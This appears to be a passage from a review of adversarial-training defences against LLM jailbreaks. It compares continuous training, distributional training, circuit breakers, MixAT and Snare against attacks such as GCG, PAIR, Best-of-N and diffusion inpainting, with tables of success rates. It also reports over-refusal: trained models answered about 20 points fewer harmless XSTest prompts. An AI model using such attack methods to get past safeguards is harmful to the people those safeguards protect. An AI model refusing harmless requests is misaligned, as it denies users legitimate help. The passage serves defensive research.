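A small experiment shows that a model can remain vulnerable to short triggers even after training on triggers of the same length. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) repeatedly searched for three-word triggers that made a sentiment classifier read negative film reviews as positive, then retrained the classifier on reviews containing those triggers. After 100 rounds, accuracy under attack had risen from 3% to 49%, so a three-word trigger still fooled the classifier on about half of the reviews. Accuracy on untouched reviews rose slightly, from 82% to 84%.

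### The loss of usefulness

Fu and colleagues measured usefulness by how often a judge preferred a model's answers to those of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. They report that the trained models won close to or more than half of the comparisons, and describe them as comparable to text-davinci-003.

This is a modest standard. On the same measure, Fu and Wang report win rates before adversarial training of 77% for Vicuna-7B, 87% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 91% for both Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. A drop from 91% to near 50% is a large loss, even if the model still matches a system from 2022. A developer with a competitive product would be unlikely to accept that loss for protection against one family of attacks.

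### Perturbing embeddings instead of searching for tokens

Fu and Wang studied continuous adversarial training, an approach that needs much less computation and that other researchers had introduced in 2024. It takes a harmful request, shifts each token's embedding slightly in the direction that makes a harmful answer more probable, and trains the model to refuse anyway. It doesn't search for attack text, and because embeddings can change smoothly, ten gradient steps are enough to find the shifts.

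Training Vicuna-7B this way took about 16 minutes, compared with 13.8 hours for 20-token suffixes. The continuous run used half as many updates, and each update was roughly 24 times as fast. By comparison, the difference in training time between 20-token and 50-token suffixes looks small.

Fu and Wang extended the regression theory to this method and proved a bound on the error under attack. The bound falls as the shifts allowed in training get larger, and it is smaller when the embedding matrix stretches its inputs by similar amounts in every direction, so they added a penalty on uneven stretching. The table shows GCG's average success rate for a single answer with 20-token suffixes, and the win rate against text-davinci-003.

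| Model | ASR, untrained | ASR, continuous training | ASR, with penalty | Win rate, untrained | Win rate, continuous training | Win rate, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 16.4% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 7.6% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 15.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
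| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 16.8% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 16.0% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

Fu and Wang conclude that the penalty gives a better balance between safety and usefulness. The evidence for this is good on Vicuna and Llama-2, but on Llama-3.1 the win rate fell by another 16 points with almost no gain against GCG. The two methods also differed in the weight given to the attack loss, which was 0.1 with the penalty and 0.5 without it. A lower weight on refusing attacks would by itself tend to preserve usefulness, so the penalty may not explain the better balance. Changing the penalty's strength fivefold on two models had no consistent effect, which adds to this doubt.

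Continuous training is faster, but it protects some models less well than training on suffixes. An attack counts as successful here if any of several answers is harmful. GCG succeeded on 25% of requests to Mistral-7B after continuous training, with five answers per request, but on only 7% after training on 20-token suffixes, even with ten answers per request. Against PAIR on Vicuna-7B, however, continuous training did much better. PAIR's success rate was 14% with five answers, or 30% with the penalty, compared with at least 42% with ten answers after suffix training. Continuous training shifts the request itself as well as anything after it, which may be why it transfers better to rewritten requests. It also left Vicuna with a win rate of 37%, so some of that safety probably comes from the model becoming worse at answering any request.

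### Rival methods and a different weak point

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) compared several defences on 100 JailbreakBench requests in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. They argue that earlier methods protect well against requests similar to those used in training but cover too few kinds of request. Their method, distributional adversarial training, uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. Given a harmful answer, this model writes many different requests that could have led to it. They kept the 16 most effective of 1,000 requests for each kind of harm, then applied continuous training to them.

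The results below are for Llama-3-8B. "Inpainting" is an attack that uses a diffusion model in the same way. The last column shows the share of prompts the model answered in XSTest, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Defence | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
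| Continuous training | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Latent training (perturbs internal activations) | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 92% | 94% | 67.2% |
| MixAT (combines GCG suffixes with continuous training) | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Distributional training | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

GCG's success rate was 9% or less against every defence, so by this measure the defences nearly stopped ordinary suffix attacks on Llama-3-8B. Readable prompts from a diffusion model broke all the earlier defences on at least 77% of requests. Resistance to longer suffixes would not have helped, because the successful prompts had no adversarial suffix.

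The new method's large advantage comes from its results against inpainting, which determines the "any attack" column and produces the same kind of prompt that the method trains on. Against the other three attacks in the table, MixAT did about as well or better. The test requests differed from those in training, so memorisation alone doesn't explain the result, but a new kind of readable attack might defeat the new method as inpainting defeated the other methods.

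Variety in the training prompts mattered. As Hu and colleagues raised the number of generated prompts per kind of harm from 1 to 16, inpainting's success rate fell from 54% to 22%. Using the 16 least effective prompts instead gave much weaker protection, so the number of examples alone doesn't explain the gain.

All four methods that train against perturbations cut the share of XSTest prompts answered by about 20 points, while scores on the MMLU exam fell by less than 3. The models kept their knowledge and became more reluctant to use it. (Circuit breakers avoided this loss, but their training had included the XSTest prompts.)

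*Snare* sets traps that lead a suffix search towards strings that fail or carry a recognisable fingerprint, instead of trying to make the model refuse every suffix. The fingerprint lets the defender trace an attack that succeeds. The rate of successful attacks without a fingerprint fell from 53% to 1%, and 87.9% of the attacks that still succeeded were traceable. If both figures describe the same set of tests, roughly 4% to 12% of attacks still got a harmful answer. Tracing helps a company that can block an account after the first offence, but it doesn't help when the attacker has downloaded the model.
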